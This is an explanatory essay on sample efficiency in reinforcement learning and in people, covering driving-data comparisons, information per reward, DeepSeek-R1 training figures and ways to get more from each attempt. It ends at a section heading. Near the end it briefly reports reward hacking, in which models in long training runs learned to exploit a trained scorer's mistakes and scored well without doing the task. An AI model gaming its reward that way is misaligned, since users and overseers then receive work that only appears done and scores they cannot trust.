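# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning and in people, and whether it limits progress to general intelligence

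## Sample efficiency and the argument from it

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner, whether a person or a computer program, needs to reach a given level of skill on a given task. Engineers also call it data efficiency. They care about it because practice with a robot or a car is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, whereas practice in a simulated game costs almost nothing. The term has also entered the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading AI systems learn from far more text, and far more trial and error, than any person encounters in a lifetime. Some writers conclude that the current way of building these systems is too wasteful to reach general intelligence. Critics reply that these writers count the wrong things, or that the waste doesn't matter.

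A sample is one unit of experience that reaches the learner from outside: a word read, a step in a game, a scored attempt at a problem. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, turned the idea into a formula. For a given task, score and algorithm,

sample efficiency = 1 / S,

where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task. An algorithm that needs twice as many samples is half as efficient. The definition looks harmless, but it rules out a good deal of ordinary talk. Nobody can say how sample-efficient people are, or language models, without first naming a task, a level, a unit and (the item most often forgotten) what the learner could already do before the first sample.

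The amount of experience a program is said to need depends on what is counted. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, written partly in answer to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the Grandmaster league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then played against versions of itself for 13,300 years of game time, by the essay's estimate. Counting every game, rather than only the human ones, makes the total about seven hundred times larger. Even when people agree on what to count, the figure can vary with the unit. A common test allows a program 100,000 steps in each of a set of old Atari games, which equals 400,000 frames of video, or a little under two hours of play.

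The measured rate of progress also depends on the score chosen as the target. Dorner used published training curves for Atari programs to measure how fast the number of frames needed to reach a given score had fallen. Sample efficiency had doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, the 2015 baseline program, and every 18 months when it was the higher score of C51, a later program.

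People often confuse sample efficiency with compute efficiency, which concerns how much calculation a learner needs, regardless of how much data it sees. According to Dorner's figures, DQN took 9.5 days to work through 200 million frames per game, while MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, took 12 hours to work through 20 billion. MuZero used a hundred times the experience in a nineteenth of the time because it ran on tens of specialised chips. Time, computation and experience are separate resources, and a developer can often use more of one to reduce the need for another.

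Final performance is the level a learner reaches after training on all the data its developers choose to supply. The best median score across 57 Atari games doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they used no more than 200 million. Dorner reads this as a sign that roughly half of the progress came from more samples. A rising score alone is therefore poor evidence of a better learning method.

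The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has the same suspicion about language models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much over the last few years, and thinks that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. Measurements on Atari show that efficiency rose there, but Patel's evidence for language models is indirect. He argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because rivals can copy data through public interfaces more easily than they can copy training tricks. This evidence is suggestive at best, since methods also spread through papers and people who change jobs.

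### How a language model learns

A language model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a unit slightly shorter than a word on average. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes lists collections of about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, while Dwarkesh puts the figure for frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no special tendency to continue a hard problem with a correct solution.

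Reinforcement learning (RL) produces that tendency. In RL, a system acts and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of current language models favour tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The model makes many attempts at the same task, each a complete try from prompt to score (papers call this a rollout or an episode). The checker scores each attempt, and the training program then raises the probability of the attempts that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. Dwarkesh observes that a student might work a textbook problem once or twice, while one widely used RL method has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

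He describes the process as a way of manufacturing data. Developers use computation to run the model against a checker until it produces good examples, then train it on those. The model must already succeed sometimes, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore also pay human experts to write worked examples and marking schemes, and Dwarkesh thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts. He bases his account of the industry on job advertisements and the revenue of data suppliers, not on any laboratory's training records.

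The score in RL is nearly always a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want. For example, developers may use passing tests as a proxy for working software, or a grader's approval as a proxy for a useful report. A proxy is loose to the extent that the score can be high when the goal hasn't been met. In chess the score and the goal are almost the same, but a program can pass a limited set of tests and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

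A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can still adapt through in-context learning, which means using material in its current input. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, and it can call an unfamiliar software library correctly after reading the documentation once, as the LessWrong reply to Byrnes points out. Learning the notation took one example if we count from the end of training, or tens of trillions of tokens plus that example if we count from random weights. Both counts are correct. The essay concludes that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one specifies what the learner brings to the task, which is persuasive and applies to people as much as to machines.

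### Learning to drive, counted three ways

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh contrasts this with the data Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars, and the comparison has become the standard example in the dispute.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars operate at Level 4, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions and nobody supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system passed 18.0 billion miles in late November 2026, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Unlike Waymo's cars, Tesla's require customers to watch the road and be ready to take over.

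Converting miles to hours at an assumed speed of 25 miles an hour gives about 10.9 million hours for Waymo and about 720 million for Tesla. Tesla's true figure is lower, because much of its distance is on faster roads, but not by enough to affect the comparison. For the second row of the table, 16 years at 14 waking hours a day is about 82,000 hours.

| What counts as the teenager's experience | Teenager | Waymo's multiple | Tesla's multiple |
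|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons only | 20 hours | about 540,000 | about 36 million |
| Lessons plus 16 years of seeing and moving | about 82,000 hours | about 130 | about 8,800 |

Changing the starting point shrinks the gap by a factor of about four thousand. Dwarkesh anticipates this and says that a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude remains. That is right using Tesla's count, but using Waymo's driverless miles the gap is closer to two orders of magnitude.

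Both fleet totals are bad measures of training data, however. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla trains inside a simulator built from its fleet's video. Tesla says its manually driven cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States alone, so the pool of driving it could record is larger than the 18 billion. Waymo's driverless miles all came after the company had judged the software fit to drive by itself, so they may have improved the software, but it didn't need them to become a passable driver.

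The second row also mixes units, since an hour a small child spends stacking blocks is not equivalent to an hour of driving. Byrnes accepts that comparing a person's 30 hours of practice with a whole fleet's data is unfair to the machine. In his fairer comparison, a general-purpose learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then get 30 hours in real cars. No known program would then be able to drive competently. Byrnes argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that route would have been far easier than the one Waymo and Tesla took.

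The essay concedes that some ideas are missing, chiefly about how to train a good world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Even so, it gives a probability of about 60 percent that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. That optimistic estimate still requires far more than 30 hours of driving. Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes's point is good evidence about current methods, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform at a size nobody has tried.

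Both rows leave out how well each party drives after learning. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for average drivers on comparable streets, and 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death, against 0.21. These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had.

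The benchmark is the average driver, and beginners crash more often than average, so a teenager fresh from 20 hours of lessons has an injury-crash rate more than five and a half times Waymo's. A comparison at equal reliability depends on which level of reliability is chosen. If the level is a new driver's, the machine's S is the amount of experience Waymo's software had taken in when it first drove that well, which cannot be read from the mileage total. If the level is Waymo's, the person's S may not exist, because average drivers with years of practice have not reached it. At that level, the claim that people learn to drive from less experience is false of the average person.

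That result compares Waymo with average drivers, who include drunk, sleepy and distracted ones, so their crash rate reflects conduct as well as skill. A sober, attentive driver may come much closer to Waymo. Waymo's figures also cover only five metropolitan areas, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways, whereas a new driver is licensed to drive on roads they have never seen. Waymo has reached a higher level on a narrower task, and a single ratio can't express both differences.

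Much of the mileage also serves to test the car's safety rather than to train it. Serious crashes are rare, so showing that a car has fewer of them takes many miles. By March 2026 Waymo had driven 5.379 million driverless miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. Waymo estimates that an average driver would have had about 1.2 over that distance. But if such crashes occur at random at the average driver's rate, the chance of having none is e^−1.2, or about 30 percent. Getting that chance below 5 percent would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash, the distance over which an average driver would have three at 0.21 per million miles. A teenager can get a licence without such evidence because the examiner watches one short drive and otherwise relies on long experience of how other people drive after passing the same test.

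Tesla's record is a reason not to treat miles driven as a measure of learning. The company has about 66 times Waymo's mileage but does not come close to matching its driverless record. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data, up from his earlier figure of 6 billion. The fleet passed 10 billion within months, and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) argues that no mileage counter can show when a system is ready to take over responsibility. It also reports that Tesla's own robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports a company figure of 10 million miles for the robotaxis in early December, but says it was unclear whether this included supervised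 driving.

Self-driving cars need so much data partly because their onboard computers have little memory. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes notes that Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes, while a frontier language model typically runs on a group of chips with about 1,128. At four bits per weight, 16 gigabytes can hold at most about 32 billion weights. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, so a manufacturer limited to a small network has to train it on more data. Byrnes doubts that memory is the obstacle. Still, the memory limit means that the gap between how much driving experience cars and people need reflects the car's hardware as well as how it learns.

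### The four premises

The argument against current methods is usually made by way of examples like this one. Set out in full, it has four premises.

1. Reinforcement learning on loose proxies learns little per attempt.
2. People reach the same competence from far less experience.
3. The difference lies in the method of learning, not in what was counted.
4. General intelligence requires learning about as efficiently as people do.

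If all four premises hold, more data and computation of the present kind will not produce general intelligence, and a different way of learning will be needed. The first premise concerns the resources used in a single attempt, which may be long and end in only a pass or a fail. The second is an observation, and the driving case shows that it can be true at one level of skill and false at another. Most of the recounting above bears on the third. The argument depends most on the fourth, because without it the other three show only that training is expensive. Whether the fourth holds also depends on how general intelligence is defined, since some definitions include speed of learning and others do not.

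Dwarkesh argues forcefully for the first three, but he is more guarded about the fourth than his essay's title suggests. He grants that developers can train models for common office tasks in advance, and that training can be extremely inefficient and still be worthwhile because what a model learns once serves billions of sessions. He has doubts about jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than now. He leaves open whether AI systems that lack human-level sample efficiency could do the research needed to achieve it.

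Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and takes the gap as evidence that AGI is not close, because nobody knows how to close the gap. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes disputes the third and fourth premises. Against the third, it attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, small deployed models and the head start that people bring to a task, and argues that known techniques and more computation will mostly close the rest. Against the fourth, it argues that even a lasting hundredfold disadvantage would not prevent rapid automation of jobs, since a second copy of a trained model needs only the computing power to run it.

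Byrnes's view doesn't fully support either side. He thinks that brains do something no existing algorithm can do, which is close to the third premise, and he says that his view of the gap is compatible with Bouchard's. But he expects the missing method to need only about as much hardware as one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. Someone can therefore accept that current methods learn too inefficiently to reach general intelligence and still think that it could arrive suddenly and with little hardware.

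## How much a single reward can teach

The claim that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning (RL) rests on a calculation about information. The philosopher Toby Ord set it out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), and Dwarkesh extended it in an essay the same year. Both start by comparing pretraining, which corrects the model at every token, with RL, in which the model may write ten thousand tokens of reasoning before a checker marks the whole attempt as a pass or a fail.

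### Counting the bits

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. News of an event that had probability p conveys −log2 p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss conveys 1 bit, and the news that a 1-in-1,024 chance came up conveys 10. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in one verdict is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

The average information in a pass-or-fail verdict reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10 percent and to 0.08 bits at 1 percent. At 1 percent, a pass conveys 6.6 bits, but there are 99 failures for every pass on average, and each failure conveys only about 0.014 bits because failure is so likely. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99 percent of the time also gets an average of 0.08 bits per verdict. Ord points out that this could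 hamper training for reliability, since many practical uses need success rates above 99 percent.

In pretraining, a token can teach a model at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Ord lowers the figure to about 11 bits for a model that knows how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of pretraining, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. He checks the last figure against round numbers for OpenAI's GPT-4. About 10^12 weights could store some 3 × 10^13 bits, and the training text had about 10^13 tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The check is weak because it estimates only the model's capacity, and the model may have stored less.

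Ord then considers attempts of two lengths. Reasoning models in 2025 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a hard contest problem, so he takes 10,000 as a fair figure for that kind of training. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses 1 million. The table shows how many times more information per token pretraining offers than reinforcement learning, assuming pretraining offers 3 bits per token.

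| Length of one attempt | Pass rate 50% (1 bit per verdict) | Pass rate 1% (0.08 bits per verdict) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | about 370,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 3 million | about 37 million |

Dwarkesh separates the two causes of the gap with an identity:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a sample here is one token in pretraining or one scored attempt in RL. Long attempts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, because the computer must process thousands of tokens to produce each sample. A low pass rate reduces the number of bits per sample, which Dwarkesh thinks people overlook. In his example, an untrained model must complete the words "The sky is". Pretraining gives it the answer, "blue", which is worth 16.6 bits to a model choosing among 100,000 equally likely tokens. Under RL, the model guesses a token at random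 and finds out only whether it was right, which it almost never is. The average guess yields about 0.00018 bits, roughly 1/90,000 as much, even though the attempt is only one token long.

Dwarkesh adds that each tenfold improvement in pass rate tends to take about the same amount of computation. So a model trained only by RL to go from one success in 100,000 attempts to reliable success would use most of its computation at pass rates so low that a verdict carries almost no information. He also claims that above a 50 percent pass rate, a verdict carries more information than the correct answer would. That can't be right on average for a learner whose probabilities are accurate, since anyone who has the answer can work out whether a guess matched it. This error doesn't affect his point about low pass rates.

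A low pass rate also makes training erratic, as the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes clear. In each group of attempts at a question, the training program gives attempt i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

where r_i is its score. Suppose the group has 16 attempts and the pass rate is 1 percent. With probability 85 percent all sixteen fail, every score equals the mean, and the group teaches nothing. If exactly one attempt passes, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. The program then applies the same weight to every token of an attempt, so it reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt and discourages the sound steps in a failed one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared this to sucking supervision through a straw.

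### A run of five million attempts

The DeepSeek paper gives enough detail to work out the ceiling for a real run. The company took its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it by RL alone, without first showing it worked solutions, to produce a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the whole run used

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 attempts.

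At one bit each, the right-or-wrong verdicts could convey at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph. DeepSeek also added a score for putting the reasoning between the required tags. If that score was also all-or-nothing, the total had three possible values, which raises the maximum to log2 3, or 1.58 bits, per attempt and 8.4 million bits overall. The tag score stops adding information once the model uses the tags every time.

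The true figure for correctness is probably well below 5.3 million bits. When a question has one right answer, anyone who knows it can work out all sixteen verdicts from the submitted answers. The verdicts therefore show only which submitted answer is right, or that none is. That leaves at most 17 possibilities, so each question provides at most log2 17, or about 4.1 bits, rather than 16. If this limit applied to every question in the run, the total would be at most 1.4 million bits. It doesn't apply to the programming questions, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

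Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is about 44 trillion bits, or eight million times the most the verdicts could have supplied.

Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 27 billion tokens during RL, less than 0.2 percent of the number it read in pretraining. Generating a token takes more compute than reading one, but the run was still short compared with pretraining, and it improved the model a lot. If bits per token measured how much a model improves, the improvement would have been negligible. So the small number of bits doesn't show that the run was wasteful, or that each bit of reward was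 worth millions of bits of pretraining.

Ord says that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. He also says that the value of information depends on what it is about. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, but text includes details that seldom matter, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord still thinks a factor of a million is large enough to have some practical effect.

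### Few bits, well aimed

The AI researcher Beren Millidge once accepted Ord's reasoning, but by July 2026 he had concluded that the opposite happens in practice. RL often takes a pretrained model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands of steps. Strong gains can appear after as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

Millidge attributes the difference to what each kind of training aims at. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an attempt at the task succeeds, so the adjustments that would help with the task are a small share of the total. In RL, only success or failure at the task changes the weights, so RL supplies far fewer bits, but nearly all of them are relevant. (Millidge sets aside errors in the reward itself.) As evidence, he cites a comparison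 with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. This gives the model a signal on every token, so by the count of bits it should do much better than RL, but in practice it does worse.

Each step includes many attempts, though. At DeepSeek's settings, ten steps contain 5,120 attempts and up to 5,120 bits of information. Millidge also starts counting after pretraining, which makes RL look more sample-efficient, just as counting only the driving lessons makes the teenager look more sample-efficient by leaving out earlier learning.

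He accepts much of the opposing argument. He says RL gets so few bits that it can teach only things close to what the model can already do, and could never teach a language from nothing. He thinks this explains "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL in which developers train the model to predict text that resembles the target tasks. Mid-training raises the pass rate enough for RL to start and leaves RL less to change. The shortage of bits would also explain why earlier game-playing programs, which began with no knowledge and learned only from the score, needed enormous amounts of play.

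Ord and Millidge can therefore both be right about the arithmetic, though they disagree about how much it matters. That depends on how far the desired skill is from what the model learned in pretraining. A few thousand well-targeted bits may be enough for a skill that is close, but no realistic number of pass/fail verdicts will teach one that is far away.

### How little has to change

One way to measure the distance is to limit how much of the model RL can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and trained only a few extra numbers. A fixed random pattern converts these numbers into small changes throughout the network, so even one number can affect every layer. They ran RL on difficult mathematics problems and tested the model on six benchmarks.

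| Numbers trained | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from retraining the whole network. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is all that anyone with the original model and the fixed pattern would need to rebuild the improved one. The training made three passes through 8,523 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass, so the verdicts could have conveyed up to about 205,000 bits. The amount of information in the reward therefore did not limit this improvement.

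It is hard to see how 208 bits could hold much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by getting it to write longer solutions. This fits both Millidge's picture of a short move in a precise direction and the worry that RL mostly brings out what the model already learned in pretraining.

The same paper compares RL with imitation on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 13 trainable numbers, RL reached 91 percent and imitation of supplied solutions reached 83. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95 and 84. Imitation needed changes to the model 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues offer an explanation close to Millidge's. They argue that a model learning from a worked solution has no way to separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, so it has to store both,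 while repeated scoring in RL lets the relevant features accumulate and the others cancel out.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. All of the tests are in mathematics. The imitation runs used solutions the model hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on its own outputs might behave differently. The starting score on GSM8K is 76 percent in the paper's text but 88.2 percent in its results table, so the gain from training 13 numbers was either about 15 points or about 3. Models from Meta's Llama family needed roughly ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues say that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

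Other researchers have reduced the number of training problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on one problem written to combine several disciplines worked even better and outperformed training on larger sets of problems.

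The "one example" in these titles is one question that the model attempts a great many times, so training still uses many samples. But the repeated attempts add little information. If the question has one right answer and the checker grades only the answer, all the verdicts together can reveal no more than that answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an answer of that kind contains at most 10 bits. Since those bits contain no information about biology, the improvement in biology must have come from abilities the model already had, which training made it use more often.

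The case also shows a limit of counting bits. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself receives nothing from outside except the rules, which fit on a page, yet such programs play better than any person. A learner can improve by working out the consequences of what it has already been told, which takes computation but no new information. Low information per attempt is therefore a reason to expect RL to need a lot of computation, but it doesn't limit the skill RL can reach.

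### Finding better attempts and learning from them

A later result complicates Millidge's observation about imitation. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), researchers saved all the attempts from an RL run, then trained the original model only to predict them, in the order they were produced. The training did not distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. The model performed as well as the one trained by RL, and with a single update per batch it closely followed RL's whole learning curve. Attempts from the last few steps were often enough to recover the final performance.

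If irrelevant tokens drowned out the useful signal, this should have failed, so the simple noise explanation looks doubtful. But the result doesn't show that the verdicts were unnecessary, because each saved batch came from a model that earlier verdicts had improved. The second model was therefore imitating a series of steadily better models. Millidge's comparison concerned a model that imitates its own successes, with no such series to follow. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, much of the computation in RL goes into discovering a better distribution of attempts, and much less into learning that distribution once it exists. This supports part of Ord's case, because discovery is the step that depends on sparse verdicts.

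It is harder to tell whether RL teaches a model to do anything the base model could not, because an ordinary accuracy score can't show this. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries. Given 64 tries, it has a 47 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. If RL raises its single-try success rate to 90 percent, the model has become reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model's pass@k should approach the RL-trained model's as k grows.

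The evidence mostly favours that reading. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), an online summary of research on reusing attempts, notes that ordinary RL tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which lowers pass@k when k is greater than one. *DeepSeek-R1* credits pretraining with much of the groundwork. The base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select and improve. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few decisions may matter a great deal in a long proof, where one wrong choice near the start ruins the rest. RL in general can go beyond its starting point, since self-play in Go produced strategies that no person had taught the program. But the experiments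 with 13 numbers and with one problem show that language models can make large gains from RL without going beyond theirs.

### Ord's prediction of narrow gains

Ord accepts that RL has worked well, and tries to reconcile this with his calculation. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns, but not the depth. DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained programs that far surpassed people at Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program was superhuman but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining produced broader abilities. For every subject that developers cared about, the text covered thousands that they hadn't thought of, and early GPT models had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord predicts that as RL takes up more of training, such surprises will become rarer and progress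 on targeted benchmarks will mean less than it used to.

DeepSeek's published results allow a rough test. After experimenting with R1-Zero, the company trained its main model, R1, in several stages and measured it after each. The first RL stage concentrated on reasoning. Accuracy on AIME rose from 59.0 to 74.0 percent, and the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,534 to 1,687. Scores on tests of general helpfulness changed much less, with AlpacaEval rising from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard falling from 77.0 to 73.2. A later RL stage added rewards for helpfulness, and AlpacaEval then rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 showed no large improvement over the company's earlier model in that area. The model improved mostly on the kinds of task it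 was rewarded for, as Ord's account predicts.

The single mathematics problem that improved biology scores is some evidence that RL's gains can be broad. But the biology benchmarks, like the mathematics, test multi-step reasoning towards a checkable answer. RL seems to transfer well between tasks that call for the same way of working, which is much narrower than the breadth of pretraining. Millidge, like Ord, expects narrow gains, but he attributes them to the choice of tasks. He argues that pretraining looks general because it trains on a huge variety of things at once, while RL on a few kinds of task improves only those kinds. If he is right, developers could make the gains broader by adding more kinds of task. On Ord's view, each added kind would still take a lot of training for the amount the model learned.

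### Getting more from each attempt

Developers choose to limit the reward to one bit per attempt, usually because a pass/fail check is easy to run and hard to dispute. A slightly finer score can carry more information. A grade with eight levels, for example, can carry 3 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

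A bigger loss comes from ignoring everything but the outcome. Dwarkesh gives the example of an entrepreneur whose company fails. The failure itself is about one bit, but she has spent years watching customers, employees and competitors, and she learns from that whatever the outcome. The usual RL methods for language models make no direct use of such observations. (A learner that builds a world model can use them, and can practise on imagined attempts as well.)

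The simplest way to learn more from attempts is to reuse them. Developers usually generate an attempt, use it for one or a few updates and throw it away. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), they accept this because an attempt at a mathematics problem requires only running the model, while older forms of RL often needed costly interaction with an environment. Still, *RL Experience Replay* reports that generating attempts can take more than 80 percent of the training budget.

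*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* tests the alternative, which is to keep recent attempts in a store and draw on each of them several times. The saving comes from the division of hardware. Suppose that generating the attempts for one update costs three times as much computation as the update itself. Without reuse, six machines must generate for every two that train, and an update costs 1 + 3 = 4 units. With five machines generating and three training, it costs 1 + 5/3, or about 2.7. The price is that some attempts come from older versions of the model, which makes the updates noisier, and that the model sees less variety. The study's analysis gives the best amount of reuse as

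y = √(μ / (ρ + 1/x)),

where y is the average number of times the trainer uses each attempt, μ is the cost of generation relative to training, x is the age in steps of the oldest attempts in the store, and ρ measures how strongly the stored attempts resemble one another. Other things being equal, if generation becomes four times as expensive, developers should reuse attempts twice as much.

In tests on mathematics problems with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights, reuse cut the computation spent on generating attempts by up to 40 percent with no loss of accuracy, according to the same summary. It also kept the model's answers more varied, and improved pass@k more than single-try accuracy. This saving is small compared with ratios in the thousands or millions, and *ReFlow* (2026), a study of similar methods, describes the evaluation as limited in scale and scope. Careless reuse can also destabilise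 training, because language models change quickly from one update to the next and stored attempts go stale, as Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. Their method favours attempts whose scores were furthest from their group's average, and it outperformed both the standard procedure and indiscriminate reuse at three model sizes. Millidge's remark that stored attempts don't work for language models now looks too strong. Still, reuse cannot raise the limit on how much a single reward can teach, because an attempt has the same reward each time it is used.

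A model learns more from each example when it imitates a stronger model, because it gets a signal on every token. DeepSeek used R1's reasoning to train several smaller models, which then surpassed the ordinary versions of the same models. The main set of examples it assembled while developing R1 contained about 805,000 items averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Most of the items were attempts that had reached the right answer. This is far more data than five million verdicts. But the method needs a stronger model to copy, and someone must first pay to train a model that discovers the skill.

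Learning from written feedback requires an evaluator that can explain what was wrong, but not a stronger model. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes a test in drug discovery, where the task is to find molecules that bind tightly to a chosen protein. A docking simulator estimates how well each candidate binds. An RL method receives one number per molecule, such as 5.037 for one candidate and 4.236 for another. The Stanford group's method, Feedback Descent, also provides an explanation, for example that the first molecule is more like a usable drug but lacks a chemical group that would help it bind to the protein. A language model uses the accumulated comments to propose a revised molecule meant to combine the strengths of both. Over many rounds, Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT, an RL method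 designed for molecules. On several proteins, it found candidates better than 99.9 percent of a database of 260,000 compounds.

A factor of 3.8 is valuable when each test costs money. But a paragraph of comments contains hundreds of times as much information as a verdict, so a count of bits would suggest a far larger gain. Most of that information is presumably redundant or does not help in choosing the next molecule. Part of the gain may also come from the language model's knowledge of chemistry from pretraining rather than from the feedback. Feedback Descent does not change the model's weights, so what it learns about one protein stays in the text it has collected.

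*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tries to move such learning into the weights. The model makes an attempt, receives written criticism and tries again. One version then trains the model to produce the improved second attempt on its first try. Another trains it to predict the criticism. Both beat strong baselines on reasoning puzzles, contest mathematics and creative writing. The approach has practical appeal because users and reviewers already write a lot of criticism that ordinary RL reduces to a number.

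Scoring every step is the most direct way around the limit, since a hundred pass/fail scores within one attempt can carry up to a hundred bits. It would also show which part of an attempt went wrong, though not how to fix it. But while a program can check a final answer against a key, judging an intermediate step usually takes another trained model. DeepSeek chose not to use such models for reasoning tasks, whether to score steps or final answers, because it had found that in long training runs the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

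## What a loose proxy adds to the cost of learning

When DeepSeek declined to use trained models as scorers, it gave up frequent feedback for feedback it could trust. The frequency of a proxy objective is how often it gives the learner a signal, and its fidelity is how well that signal agrees with the goal. In chess, checkmate comes at most once a game but always identifies the winner. The count of captured pieces changes every few moves, but a player who tries only to maximise it will walk into traps.

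*Against RL*, an essay from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, criticizes RL for learning little from each piece of data and for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. Much of the waste comes from infrequent feedback, and the hacking comes from low fidelity, meaning that the reward doesn't closely track the task. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. How much low fidelity harms learning depends mostly on whether the grader's errors are random.

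### Random errors

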